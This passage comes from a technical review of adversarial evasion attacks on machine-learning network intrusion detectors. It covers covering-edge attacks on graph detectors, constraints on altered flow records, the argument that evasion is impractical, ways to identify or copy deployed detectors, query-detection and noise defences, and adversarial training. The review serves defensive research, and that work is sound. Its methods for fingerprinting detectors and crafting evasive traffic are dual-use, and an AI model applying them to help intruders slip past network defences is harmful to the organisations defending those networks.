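| Argus, CI-2017 | 145 of 215 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGRNN, CI-2017 | 3 of 119 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

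The table omits four pairs of system and dataset because the system flagged no malicious edges even before the attacker added covering edges. None of the three systems flagged any of the 355 malicious edges on Campus, and Euler flagged none of the 76 on CI-2017. An ASR calculated over all malicious edges would be 100% for these pairs without any covering edges. The 100% ASR against VGRNN on CI-2017 is weak evidence because it is based on only three edges.

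On LANL, adding two covering edges hid almost everything the three systems had caught. Evading the same systems took more edges on OpTC, where VGRNN still caught 6% of the edges after 50 additions. Argus lost every detection on LANL and none on CI-2017, so its design alone can't explain its resistance.

Argus's poor detection on CI-2017 also makes its resistance there less impressive. It had already missed 70 of the 215 malicious edges (33%) before the evasion attack. With its own settings, its average precision on this dataset was only 0.002, so nearly all its alerts would be false at most thresholds. Zhao and Hassan don't report false-positive rates with the evasion results, so Argus may have kept flagging the malicious edges simply because it flags a lot of ordinary traffic too.

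An intruder could easily add a few connections from a machine they already control. Choosing those connections as the test did requires the detector's gradients, so an outsider would probably need more covering edges or a good surrogate model. Zhao and Hassan cite an earlier black-box test that also evaded detection on LANL, which suggests that attackers don't always need full knowledge of the model.

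## Which altered records could be real traffic

Most published success rates count altered flow records, many of which an exporter could not produce from any real packets. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* that existing attack functions frequently break the rules that network traffic must follow.

### Why a row may match no packets

A connection with 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a duration of 2 seconds must have a mean packet size of 4,000 / 10 = 400 bytes and a rate of 4,000 / 2 = 2,000 bytes per second. A flow record may list all five numbers, and a classifier reads them as five separate features. An attack function can therefore raise the mean size to 440 bytes and leave the other four unchanged. No real connection has those values, because ten packets averaging 440 bytes contain 4,400 bytes. An intruder who really adds 400 bytes also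 raises the rate to 2,200 bytes per second, unless the connection lasts 2.2 seconds.

FGSM almost always breaks arithmetic links between features, because it moves every scaled feature by the same amount, ε. Suppose a record has 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 400 bytes, and the features are scaled from ranges of 0 to 1,000 packets, 0 to 1,000,000 bytes and 0 to 1,500 bytes. With ε = 0.01, FGSM might add 10 packets, 10,000 bytes and 15 bytes of mean size. The altered record would then list a mean of 415 bytes, but its 14,000 bytes and 20 packets give a mean of 700.

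Respecting the links usually makes evasion harder. Suppose a linear detector gives total bytes a weight of 2 and mean size a weight of −1, with scaled ranges of 0 to 100,000 and 0 to 1,500 bytes. An attack function that treats the two as independent could remove 1,000 bytes and raise the mean size by 100, which lowers the score by 0.02 + 0.067 = 0.087. But ten packets can't contain fewer bytes and have a larger mean size. If the intruder adds 1,000 bytes instead, the mean size does rise by 100, but the extra bytes push the score up by 0.02, so it falls by only 0.047. The effect of a real change in the byte count b is the sum of its effects through every feature that depends on b:

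df/db = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/db)

An ordinary gradient attack uses only the first factor in each product.

Protocols also restrict some values. The time-to-live field has one byte, so it can't hold 257, and a UDP connection has no TCP flags. Preprocessing usually turns the protocol into several columns of zeros and ones, and an attack function can easily produce a record that is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP, which is also impossible in real traffic.

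The other machine also determines part of the record. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) lists the number, size and timing of the packets that come back among the features an intruder can't set directly. If the server sends four of ten packets, the intruder chooses the size of only the other six. A longer request may also draw a longer reply, which changes features the intruder meant to leave alone.

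Finally, the intrusion still has to work. A flood that slows to one packet a minute may look benign, but it no longer overwhelms anything. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) that this is hard to test, because a flood's success depends on the network it hits and it is difficult to know whether a scan's results were useful to the intruder. elShehaby and Matrawy, citing an earlier survey, write that tests of altered packets generally don't check whether the intrusion still works.

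### Writing the rules down

Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned these limits into conditions on the altered record x*:

| Constraint | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mutability | x*ᵢ = xᵢ for features the intruder can't change, such as protocol and service |
| Value | min ≤ x*ᵢ ≤ max for continuous features; 0 or 1 for binary ones; the columns of one category sum to 1 |
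| Dependency | if a relation R(xᵢ, xⱼ) held before the change, R(x*ᵢ, x*ⱼ) holds after it |
| Distribution | each feature's mean and standard deviation stay close to their original values |

R can be exact, such as bytes = packets × mean size, or statistical, such as a regression line fitted to two features. Only an exact relation can show that a record is impossible, because real connections often stray from regression lines. The value constraint has a similar weakness if the minimum and maximum come from the dataset, since a real connection can last longer than any in the recording. The distribution constraint describes a whole set of records, and a real record can be unusual for that set. These rules can therefore reject records that an intruder could produce.

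Other constraints are too loose. Alhussien and colleagues treat the number of bytes the destination server returns as a feature that the intruder can change, although the server sends those bytes.

Checking an exact relation also requires the formula that the exporter uses. The paper gives the average gap between packets as duration divided by the number of packets, which is 0.2 seconds in the example. Ten packets have nine gaps, so an exporter that averages the gaps reports 0.22 seconds. A checker with the wrong formula would reject genuine traffic, so a tester should first run the checker on unaltered records.

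To enforce the rules, Alhussien and colleagues run the attack function first and then project the result onto each constraint in turn, moving it to a value that satisfies the rule. If a record has 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 440, projection might return the mean to 400. This can undo the change that made the record look benign. Projection can also break one rule while repairing another. For example, if it raises the byte count to 4,400 after it has checked the byte rate, the rate will be wrong again.

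*Classify Me Correctly if You Can* (Rusch, Jodeiri Akbarfam and colleagues, 2024) checks the attack function's output without changing it. Its validator has rules for TCP, UDP and other traffic, and a record is usable only if it evades the classifier and satisfies every rule that applies to it. This avoids damage from projection but wastes the computation spent on records that fail. *PANTS* (2024) instead combines PGD or ZOO with a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, so that the output corresponds to traffic someone could send.

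Sheatsley and colleagues build the rules into the search itself. They call the protocol a primary feature, because its value limits what other features can be, and write each rule as an implication:

xₖ ⇒ (x₁ ∈ Y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∈ Y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∈ Yₙ)

If a record has a given primary feature, such as TCP, every other feature must take a value permitted for it. For example, a TCP connection must have a port between 1 and 65,535. The rules are learned from the training data and allow any combination that appears in at least one training record. In NSL-KDD, after each category has become a separate column, TCP records can use 112 features, UDP records 27, and ICMP records 29.

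Their attack function is a version of JSMA that can raise or lower features. If it picks a service that exists only over TCP for a record that uses UDP, it switches the record to TCP and zeroes any features that TCP doesn't allow. The result obeys the rules, but it describes a different connection from the one the intruder wanted to hide. The rules also don't check whether related features agree arithmetically. A continuous feature may take any scaled value from 0 to 1, so a record with 10 packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 440 bytes would pass, even though the mean should be 400.

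### What constraints do to success rates

Alhussien and colleagues ran the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on a neural network that was 95% accurate, and the ZOO attack on a decision tree. They used two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23. IoT-23 contains traffic recorded in 2018 and 2019 from infected and uninfected Internet-of-Things devices.

| Dataset and attack function | Target | ASR without constraints | ASR with constraints |
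|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, DeepFool | Neural network | 99.99% | 0.001% or less |
| UNSW-NB15, Carlini-Wagner | Neural network | 99.30% | 42.20% |
| UNSW-NB15, ZOO | Decision tree | 20.4% | 19.5% |
| IoT-23, DeepFool | Neural network | 95.15% | 34.36% |

These rates include false alarms on altered benign records. When the researchers altered only malicious records, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner succeeded about as often, but ZOO's highest attack success rate on UNSW-NB15 was 0.088. The paper mixes fractions and percentages, so this could mean 8.8% or 0.088%. Either way, false alarms account for much of ZOO's 20%.

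With the constraints applied, DeepFool went from slightly ahead of Carlini-Wagner on UNSW-NB15 to almost complete failure. Alhussien and colleagues attribute the difference to Carlini-Wagner minimising distance, but DeepFool does that too. DeepFool may instead have overshot the boundary, as it may have done in Alatawi's test, which could also explain why 99.80% of its unconstrained records fooled a second network. If the overshoot produced values that no connection could have, projection would have reversed most of the change.

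Before projection, most records from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were invalid. Projection raised the valid share to 80.88% for DeepFool and 75.85% for Carlini-Wagner. Alhussien and colleagues attribute the remaining invalid records to outliers in the data and to relations that the changes disturbed. Some of these invalid records may be included in the ASR as successes. If Carlini-Wagner's 42.20% ASR and 75.85% valid share describe the same records, up to 24% of all the records could have evaded the network while breaking a rule, leaving as few as 18% that evaded it and obeyed the rules.

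ZOO's valid share rose from 75.34% to 100%. The paper attributes the high starting share to using a surrogate. A simpler explanation is that ZOO failed on most records and may have left many of them nearly unchanged, and an unchanged record is valid. The valid share is therefore hard to interpret without the attack success rate (ASR), and a study should report how many records are valid and also evade the detector.

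Alhussien and colleagues tested transfer on a second network with the same layers but a different training algorithm. Carlini-Wagner's constrained records fooled both networks about equally often, while DeepFool had few successful records left to transfer under the constraints. Few records from either attack fooled a deep belief network, which has a different design, and constraints made little difference. The paper contradicts itself on ZOO, reporting in one place that ZOO's constrained records hardly ever transferred from the decision tree to gradient boosting, and in another that they fooled gradient boosting 35.4% of the time before any defence.

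Constraints also affected how well a defence against one attack worked against another. Adversarial training on Carlini-Wagner's records cut that attack's success rate (ASR) on one network from 42.20% to 9% with constraints and from 99.30% to 7% without them. Against DeepFool's records, the same training cut the unconstrained ASR from 99.3% to 33%, but the constrained ASR only from 47.7% to 45%. The DeepFool comparison is hard to trust because constrained DeepFool had almost never succeeded on this dataset in the earlier test.

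### Near-complete success under looser rules

Sheatsley and colleagues, by contrast, found that constraints did not make attacks less successful. Given full knowledge of the network, their version of JSMA succeeded at least 99% of the time on NSL-KDD and 100% of the time on UNSW-NB15, as often as on images, which have no such constraints. In one NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record.

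The success rates are calculated only from malicious records that the network detected before alteration. In that run, the network had already passed 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records (39%) as benign, so the rate covers the other 3,884. The method hid nearly all floods and probes but only 4% of the intrusions in which an ordinary user gains administrator rights.

The choice of features raises a more serious doubt about whether the altered records still describe the original attacks. The most frequent changes set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and increased a count of operations on access-control files, because records with those values in NSL-KDD are mostly benign. An intruder breaking into a web server has to use the web service, so a record changed to IRC could be real traffic but no longer describes that intrusion.

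Sheatsley and colleagues tried to answer this objection by fixing features at random. They tested 55,723 combinations of fixed features on the 317 malicious records that the network classified most confidently, producing 17.7 million altered records. The success rate began to fall when the attack could change only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. This shows that the network's weakness isn't confined to a few features. But the features an intruder controls are not a random sample, and a random five can include properties of the reply or the service, which may be the ones that help the attack most.

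Alhussien and colleagues applied their own, stricter constraints to JSMA and got a lower attack success rate on UNSW-NB15 than Sheatsley and colleagues had. The constraints gave the attacker fewer choices but did not make the model harder to fool, although Alhussien and colleagues write that they made it more robust. Whether the lower rate is more accurate depends on how many of the excluded records an intruder could have produced.

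Rusch and colleagues applied their validator to HopSkipJump and ZOO on the same two datasets that Alhussien and colleagues used. They attacked XGBoost and a neural network, each with and without a defence, at three iteration limits, for a total of 48 configurations. They conclude that black-box evasion remains a threat despite the constraints. However, both attacks need the detector's output for each query. The validator also checks flow records, although they call it a packet validator. A record that passes breaks none of the listed rules, but this doesn't show that anyone has produced the traffic.

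### The case that evasion is impractical

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that such results say little about real networks. In a draft of March 2026, they reviewed research published since 2022 and drew an attack tree, a diagram of everything an attacker must achieve. One branch requires access to the row of features inside the detector, which an outsider doesn't have. The other requires altered packets that remain valid, still do harm and produce the intended features after the detector has extracted and scaled them. An attacker on this second branch still has to know which features matter.

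An attacker who doesn't know the model may still need to know which features it reads and how the exporter calculates them. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that a test that supplies this information, as many "black-box" tests do, isn't really black-box. They also ask why someone with enough control of the detector to query it freely would need a sophisticated attack function when trial and error would do.

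Their own experiment concerns retraining. They trained a feed-forward network, a CNN and a linear support vector machine on 50 features from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and retrained each one daily on a random sample of that day's records and those of all earlier days. The simulated attacker had full knowledge of the model on the first day. elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set with FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, and tested the models again after one and two rounds of retraining. None of the retraining data contained altered records. For PGD, the table shows attack recall first and accuracy second:

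| Detector | Unaltered | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 100% / 99.7% | 50.1% / 75.0% | 89.6% / 94.6% | 86.1% / 92.9% |
| CNN | 100% / 99.7% | 92.0% / 58.4% | 96.9% / 93.0% | 98.2% / 97.1% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% / 99.8% | 0% / 15.0% | 100% / 99.8% | 100% / 99.8% |

The feed-forward network gives the clearest support for retraining. The attack success rate against it fell from about 50% to 10% after one day, then rose to 14% after two. For the CNN, retraining mainly reduced false alarms. The CNN still caught 92% of the altered intrusions on the first day, so there was little evasion to prevent, but its accuracy fell to 58.4% because it flagged about 75% of the altered benign records. The 75% is calculated from its recall and accuracy, assuming the classes are equal in size.

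The support vector machine's recovery looks too good. FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method all reduced its recall to zero, but after one retraining every measure returned to its value on unaltered data, to three decimal places. A linear model retrained on much of the same data would normally keep similar weights, so changes aimed at the old weights should still reduce its performance somewhat. The paper doesn't explain this, and it gives no perturbation budget.

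The dataset may also exaggerate the benefit of daily updates. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains different staged intrusions on different days, so a daily update can change the model far more than it would on a network where traffic stays much the same. An older copy of a detector is in effect a surrogate for the current one, so records altered to fool the older copy may also fool the current one. Sheatsley and colleagues trained five networks of the same design on separate fifths of NSL-KDD, and between 51% and 93% of the records that fooled one also fooled another, depending on the pair. However, those fifths were random parts of one recording, so they differed less than traffic from two different days might.

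elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that retraining can leave old weaknesses in place or even create new ones. Despite their title, they also write that they do not claim evasion can't harm these detectors.

### What an attacker needs and what studies assume

Apruzzese and colleagues divide an attacker's power into five elements: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to change either packets or features. Several of these depend on how the targeted organisation obtained its detector. Staff at an organisation that built its own have the model and the training data, but administrators of a purchased detector may see only alerts, so an attacker who stole an administrator's password would not necessarily get the model.

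The table compares the outsider whom Apruzzese and colleagues consider realistic with the attackers in the tests above:

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Model | Feedback | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic outsider | None | Guesses some | Unknown | None | Packets |
| Alhussien and colleagues, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner | Possibly available | Known | Known | Not needed | Flow records |
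| Sheatsley and colleagues, transfer | Another part of the same dataset | Known | Surrogate only | None | Flow records |
| Rusch and colleagues | Not needed | Known | Unknown | Answers to queries | Flow records |
| elShehaby and Matrawy, retraining | Not needed | Known | Known, but one or two days old | None | Flow records |

No test in the table matches the first row. elShehaby and Matrawy chose a strong attacker because they reasoned that a defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge should also work against one who knows less. That doesn't hold for an attacker who never used the model's gradients, because alterations that don't depend on the old model remain just as effective when the model changes.

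The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sheatsley et al. and Rusch et al. show that protocol rules alone don't stop an attacker who has the model or can query it. elShehaby and Matrawy's best argument is that outsiders rarely have either kind of access, which would hold even if retraining had no effect.

Some research, such as Bushur's, starts from packets, so the altered traffic can exist. elShehaby and Matrawy examine three other studies that they consider close to practical. In one, published in 2023, infected machines record traffic on their own network, train a surrogate model on it and alter only the duration, packet count and byte count of their connections. However, the test gave the attacker half of the target's training data. In another, the attacker infers the detector's behaviour from indirect signs such as response times, which also vary with network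 load. This attack needs long access, which administrators might notice.

The remaining study, from 2024, adds random padding to packets from infected machines. The intruder needs no model, training data or feedback to do this, and elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on it. But the results are inconsistent. Padding can make an intrusion easier to detect, and without feedback the intruder can't tell whether it has helped.

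## Identifying the model behind a deployed detector

An outsider who knew what kind of model a company runs could choose an attack function that suits it and train a better surrogate. Researchers have studied three versions of this problem: identifying the model's family, such as random forest or neural network; checking whether it is a specific model the attacker already has, such as a product anyone can buy; and training a new model that gives the same predictions. All three normally require predictions from the target, and most of the evidence comes from online prediction services and image classifiers, which return predictions to anyone who queries them.

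### What it is worth to know the learner

Suppose a company is equally likely to run either of two learners. Attack A evades the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. Attack B evades them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who can't tell the learners apart does best with A, which succeeds (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 60% of the time. An attacker who always knows the learner uses A on the first and B on the second, and succeeds (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 85% of the time.

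If the identification is right with probability q, then

success = ½ · [0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)] + ½ · [0.8q + 0.3(1 − q)] = 0.25 + 0.6q

At q = 0.8 this gives 73%. Below q = 0.58, the attacker would do better to ignore the identification and use A every time.

Identification helps less if the attacker can already guess which learner a company uses. If 90% of such companies run the first learner, using A alone succeeds 84% of the time. Acting on an identification that is right 80% of the time lowers the success rate to about 75%, because most results that point to the second learner are wrong.

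If one attack works best on every learner, knowing the learner's family doesn't help an attacker choose between attacks. Alatawi's transfer test may come close to this case. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool had the highest median success rates, while the success of HopSkipJump and the Euclidean version of Carlini-Wagner depended more on the target. But these are medians, so the same attack may not have been best against all fifteen learners.

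Even then, knowing the model's family may help the attacker choose a surrogate. For example, in Zhang, Han and colleagues' tests, a perceptron was a poor surrogate for XGBoost.

### Why answers can reveal the family

Different learners produce scores that change in different ways as the input changes. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, an early paper on copying models, gives the score of a logistic regression as

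f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where w is the list of weights and β is a constant. (*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) also covers support vector machines and trees.) Taking log[f / (1 − f)] undoes the curve and leaves w·x + β, which changes by the same amount for the same step anywhere in feature space. With n features there are n + 1 unknown numbers, so n + 1 suitable scores determine the whole model. If further scores don't fit, the model isn't linear.

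A decision tree with 50 leaves can return at most 50 different scores. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel gives almost the same score everywhere far from its training data, because each training record's influence fades with distance. A neural network's scores have no equally simple pattern that identifies the model.

Nearest-neighbour scores also change in steps, but the boundaries between the steps can run at any angle, whereas a tree's are always perpendicular to one feature's axis. The nearest-neighbour boundaries also depend on the number of neighbours used. *Multifamily Malware Models* (2022) gives an example of a point that falls in one class with one neighbour and in the other with three.

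Most of this information disappears if the detector returns only "benign" or "malicious". Most small changes to an input leave the label the same whatever the learner, so a linear model's output changes in steps, just as a tree's does. The learners then differ only in the shape of their decision boundaries, and an outsider would have to locate many points on the boundary to determine its shape. A small piece of a curved boundary looks nearly straight, so a neural network is easy to confuse with a linear model.

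### Naming the family

In *Sniffer*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) used these differences to build a system that tests for trees, kernel models, linear models and neural networks. They designed it for online prediction services that charge for each answer, and prepared it for five commercial platforms. The system requires the model's scores, the number of features and their approximate ranges.

The four-page demonstration gives no accuracy figure, so the q in the formula above is unknown. The system has no test for nearest neighbours. Its tree test looks for scores that stay constant under small changes to the input, so it would probably mistake a nearest-neighbour classifier for a tree. To tell neural network designs apart, the system computes altered inputs on several local networks and picks the design whose inputs fool the target most often. In Alatawi's results, the learner most like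 the surrogate was one of the hardest to fool, which suggests that this method could pick the wrong design.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) measured how accurately a model's family can be identified from its answers, but only for image classifiers. The experiment used 19 networks from five architecture families. A trained predictor named the right family 90.4% of the time from the answers to 100 images, and 94.8% of the time with 1,000 images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All five families are neural networks, so the result doesn't show how easily an outsider could tell a neural network from a random forest.

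### Recognising a model the attacker already has

Two classifiers with similar accuracy usually make different mistakes, and a modified copy of a model tends to repeat the original's mistakes. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2023), in *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, used this to identify image classifiers from their outputs on unaltered photographs. They tested 35 public models and 1,046 variants, made by methods such as removing some weights or compressing the input images.

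When the hidden model was one of those already in the collection, a few well-chosen images were enough. Confirming or rejecting a suspicion took at most three queries, and finding the right model without a suspicion took at most five. Recognising an unknown variant is harder, so they measured how closely its answers follow those of a known model:

D = 1 − I(Z; Y) / H(Z, Y)

Z and Y are the outputs of the hidden and known models, respectively. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the joint entropy H measures the uncertainty of Z and Y together. D is 0 if the two models always give the same outputs and 1 if their outputs are unrelated. When each output is a single label, the method records only whether the label is correct.

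With a false-positive rate of 5%, this method recognised 95% of variants after 150 queries. When the model returned its three most likely labels instead of one, 110 queries were enough. For these tests, the researchers chose images so that the suspected model misclassified 70% of them, because images that every model classifies correctly do not help tell models apart.

This requirement makes the method hard to apply to intrusion detectors. The photograph classifiers were typically 70 to 85% accurate, so they would misclassify about 15 to 30 of every 100 random images. Raj and colleagues' random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered traffic, so it would misclassify about one random record in 5,000. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle almost perfect classifiers. An attacker who had a copy of the suspected detector could search for its mistakes in advance, but would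 then have to generate traffic that produces those records.

The method also can't recognise a model trained from scratch, so it doesn't threaten a company that trains a detector on its own traffic. It might threaten customers of a vendor that ships everyone the same trained model.

### Copying an intrusion detector

In *Roubo de Modelo para Ataque Adversarial em Sistemas de Detecção de Intrusão* (2024), Moreira, da Rocha and colleagues tried to copy intrusion detectors. They trained six learners on CICIDS2017 and let a simulated attacker see only the labels the learners returned. The attacker submitted flow records from the same dataset, added an equal number of slightly noisy copies with the same labels, and trained a decision tree on the combined data.

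They wanted to learn which features the target relies on, so they compared its 15 most important features with the copy's. For five of the learners, the estimated overlap was between 0.81 and 0.93 after 400 labelled records. For the random forest, it was 0.67 after 3,600 records. Earlier methods, which stopped when the copy's accuracy equalled the target's, had reached at most 0.55.

The comparison favours the new method because it kept collecting labels until its own estimate of the overlap passed 0.6, so every reported success is above 0.6 by design. When the researchers checked one copy against the target's actual feature ranking, 8 of the 15 features matched, an overlap of 0.53. They give the error as about 0.13%, but the difference between 0.67 and 0.53 is about 13 percentage points. The checked overlap is below both the 0.6 target and the best earlier result, though still well above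 chance, since two random sets of 15 from 78 features would share about three.

Feature overlap also doesn't show that the copy assigns the same labels as the target. Moreira and colleagues report neither how often the labels agree nor whether records altered to fool the copy also evade the target. Even a high agreement rate could be misleading, since a copy that labels every record "benign" would agree with a perfect detector on most records.

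*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) concludes that how well a model can be copied depends heavily on the number of queries and the design of the copy. Moreira and colleagues' results on their second dataset, of Internet-of-Things traffic, fit this conclusion. When copying a logistic regression, a random forest reached an estimated overlap of 1.0 after 400 records, while a single tree reached only 0.60 after 3,200.

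The data an attacker uses to query a detector also affects how well they can copy it. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies of a medical-image classifier reached only 37 to 40% accuracy when the queries came from quite different image collections. An outsider who has no traffic from the target's network may have similar difficulty copying its detector.

| Study | Aim | Target | Result | Network detector? |
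|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Name the family | Online prediction services | No accuracy given | No |
| *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* | Name the family | Five designs of image network | 90.4% right with 100 queries | No |
| Maho and colleagues | Recognise a model | 1,081 image classifiers | 95% recognised with 150 queries | No |
| Moreira and colleagues | Copy the behaviour | Intrusion detectors | Estimated feature overlap of 0.60 to 1.0 | Yes, on flow records |
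| *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* | Copy the behaviour | Medical-image classifier | Copy 37 to 40% accurate | No |

### What a passive detector gives away

According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), an attacker can copy a model if they can query it repeatedly and its responses are specific enough to learn from. A detector that only sends alerts to its owner meets neither condition, so even after 10,000 connections, an outsider has no evidence about which learner it uses, such as a forest or a neural network.

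The owner may then act on an alert in ways an outsider can notice. Automatic blocking is the clearest of these, but it is still a noisy signal because connections also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a busy server. Suppose a system blocks 50 of an outsider's 1,000 connections, and 10% of the other 950 fail for ordinary reasons. The outsider sees 145 failures, of which only about a third come from the detector. A lasting ban on an address is easier to interpret, but it also ends the probing from that address.

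*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) also considers response time and resource use as possible leaks, but doesn't measure how reliably either reveals the detector's verdict. A detector that reads a mirrored copy of the traffic adds no delay to the connection, so response time is a more plausible leak when traffic has to pass through the detector before it reaches the server. An outsider normally can't see how hard the detector's processor is working.

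### Limiting the answers

Owners who must return answers, such as a company selling detection as an online service, can return less detail. Returning labels without scores would defeat Sniffer's tests for trees and linear models, but it would not stop an attacker from achieving the other two aims. Maho and colleagues needed only labels, and in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* the copy trained on labels was slightly more accurate than the one trained on scores (40.15% against 37.06%).

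A system that blocks traffic can't hide its verdicts completely. Delaying blocks or applying them in batches would make it harder to link a block to a particular connection, but any intrusion would continue in the meantime.

### Detecting similar queries

An attacker searching for an evasive record submits many slightly different versions of the same input. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues proposed detecting these searches by storing a compact fingerprint of every query. Similar inputs have overlapping fingerprints, so the system rejects any query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one.

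It detected seven of eight query-based attacks on image classifiers after two to nine queries on average, and the eighth, the Boundary attack, after fewer than 50. Rejecting the detected queries reduced the success rate of all eight to zero. Fingerprints are also much faster to compare than complete inputs. With a million stored images, two earlier defences adapted to compare queries across all accounts would have taken 69 and 241 times as long to answer each query as the classifier alone.

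Blacklight ignores who sent a query, so attackers can't evade it just by changing accounts. In one example, a defence that banned accounts rejected only 6 of 328 queries because the attacker moved to a new account after each ban. The query detector of Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras has a similar weakness because it tracks queries by address.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on images and some text, but not on network traffic. The method assumes that harmless queries are rarely near-duplicates, which is reasonable for photographs but doubtful for flow records, which are often duplicates. A network version of Blacklight might therefore reject a lot of routine traffic.

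Similarity detection also misses other kinds of probing. Maho and colleagues' photographs don't resemble one another, so their queries would probably go undetected. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that train a substitute model from Blacklight's scope and suggest combining it with adversarial training to defend against them.

### Adding noise when someone seems to be probing

The defence that Ennaji and colleagues proposed in December 2025 tries to make the attacker's observations unreliable. It monitors traffic features together with response time and processor use, and looks for sudden changes that might indicate probing. It then adds random noise to the features before the detector reads them:

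x′ᵢ = xᵢ + U(−εᵢ, εᵢ), with εᵢ = ε_base + α · δᵢ

U is a random number between the two limits, δᵢ measures how far feature i is from its usual values, and α sets how strongly the defence reacts. The defence therefore adds the most noise to features that an attacker seems to be testing.

The researchers tested it with a random forest on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and report that it raised accuracy under all three attacks they tried. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a detector that never raises an alert, calculated from the share of malicious records.

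| Attack | Accuracy, before → after defence | Attack recall, before → after defence | Accuracy with no alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% → 89.1% | 0.18 → 0.03 | 89.1% |
| Transfer | 25.5% → 61.5% | 0.95 → 0.42 | 89.1% |
| Decision boundary | 17% → 90% | 0.10 → 0.01 | 90% |

The defence lowered attack recall in every case, so the detector missed more intrusions. Accuracy rose because most records are benign and the defence reduced false alarms. Under the transfer attack, the share of benign traffic that passed rose from 17% to about 64%, which is a benefit. Under silent probing, however, the defended detector was no more accurate than one that never raises an alert.

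Some of the figures are also unreliable. The text gives the accuracy after the transfer attack as 89.1%, but the results table gives 61.5%. The decision-boundary test used only 100 records, and the recall and accuracy before the defence imply that 10 of them were malicious. With 10 malicious records, recall could be 0 or 0.1, but not the reported 0.01.

Ennaji and colleagues also report 99.25% accuracy and an attack recall of 0.97 when the defence activates only on suspicion. It activated for 100 of 1,314,720 records, too few to noticeably affect either number, and both equal the forest's results with no attack and no defence. The experiment shows that a rarely activated defence does little harm to ordinary detection. A defence against probing is supposed to make attackers use more queries or learn less about the model, and the experiment doesn't show whether this one did either.

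## What adversarial training and ensembles change

Defenders can retrain a detector on altered records, combine several learners, or do both. Alatawi did both and reports that the average attack success rate fell from 0.56 without a defence to 0.03. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the defence. If the rate stayed that low against such an attacker, the problem would be close to solved.

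### Training on altered records

In its strict form, adversarial training solves a min-max problem. An inner search finds the change to each record that the current model handles worst, and an outer one adjusts the model to do better on the changed records. Mukhef, Ali and Ibrahim (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Network IDS (Structured Data)*, use a version that also gives some weight to unaltered records:

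min over θ of E[ (1 − λ) · ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss and y for the correct label. The change δ must stay within the budget, and E is the average over the training records. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with λ = 1 the model trains only on the worst-case copies.

In the linear detector from the earlier examples, a malicious record scores 0.5 above the threshold. At ε = 0.1, the worst change lowers that to 0.15. Under the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), the record's loss rises from 0.47 to 0.62, and with λ = 0.5 the record contributes their average, 0.55, to the training loss. For any linear model, the worst score of a malicious record is f(x) − ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so training can improve the worst score by raising f(x) or by shrinking the weights.

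A neural network has no such formula, so training usually uses PGD for the inner search. The worst change depends on the model, so PGD has to run again after each weight update. With 40 steps of PGD, every update needs about 40 extra gradient calculations.

Many studies use a method that takes less computation. They run the attack functions once, label the results malicious, add them to the training set and retrain. This works for any learner, including trees, but the added records cover only the old model's weaknesses. Suppose a tree flags records with a feature above 0.45, and an attack function moves an intrusion from 0.50 to 0.40. If there are benign records on both sides of 0.40, the retrained tree may add a narrow malicious band from 0.39 to 0.41. It then catches every record altered in the old way, but an attacker can still evade it by moving the intrusion to 0.42.

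In *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, Debicha (2023) tested adversarial training on a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. Before retraining, PGD cut the network's accuracy from 99.61% to 8.85%. Debicha added records altered by PGD to the training data, retrained the network and attacked it with PGD again. Small changes to the records now reduced accuracy less, but large ones still reduced it considerably. Training on larger changes helped up to a point, while raising the share of altered records from 30% to 90% made no consistent difference. Accuracy on unaltered records fell slightly.

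### What a vote can do

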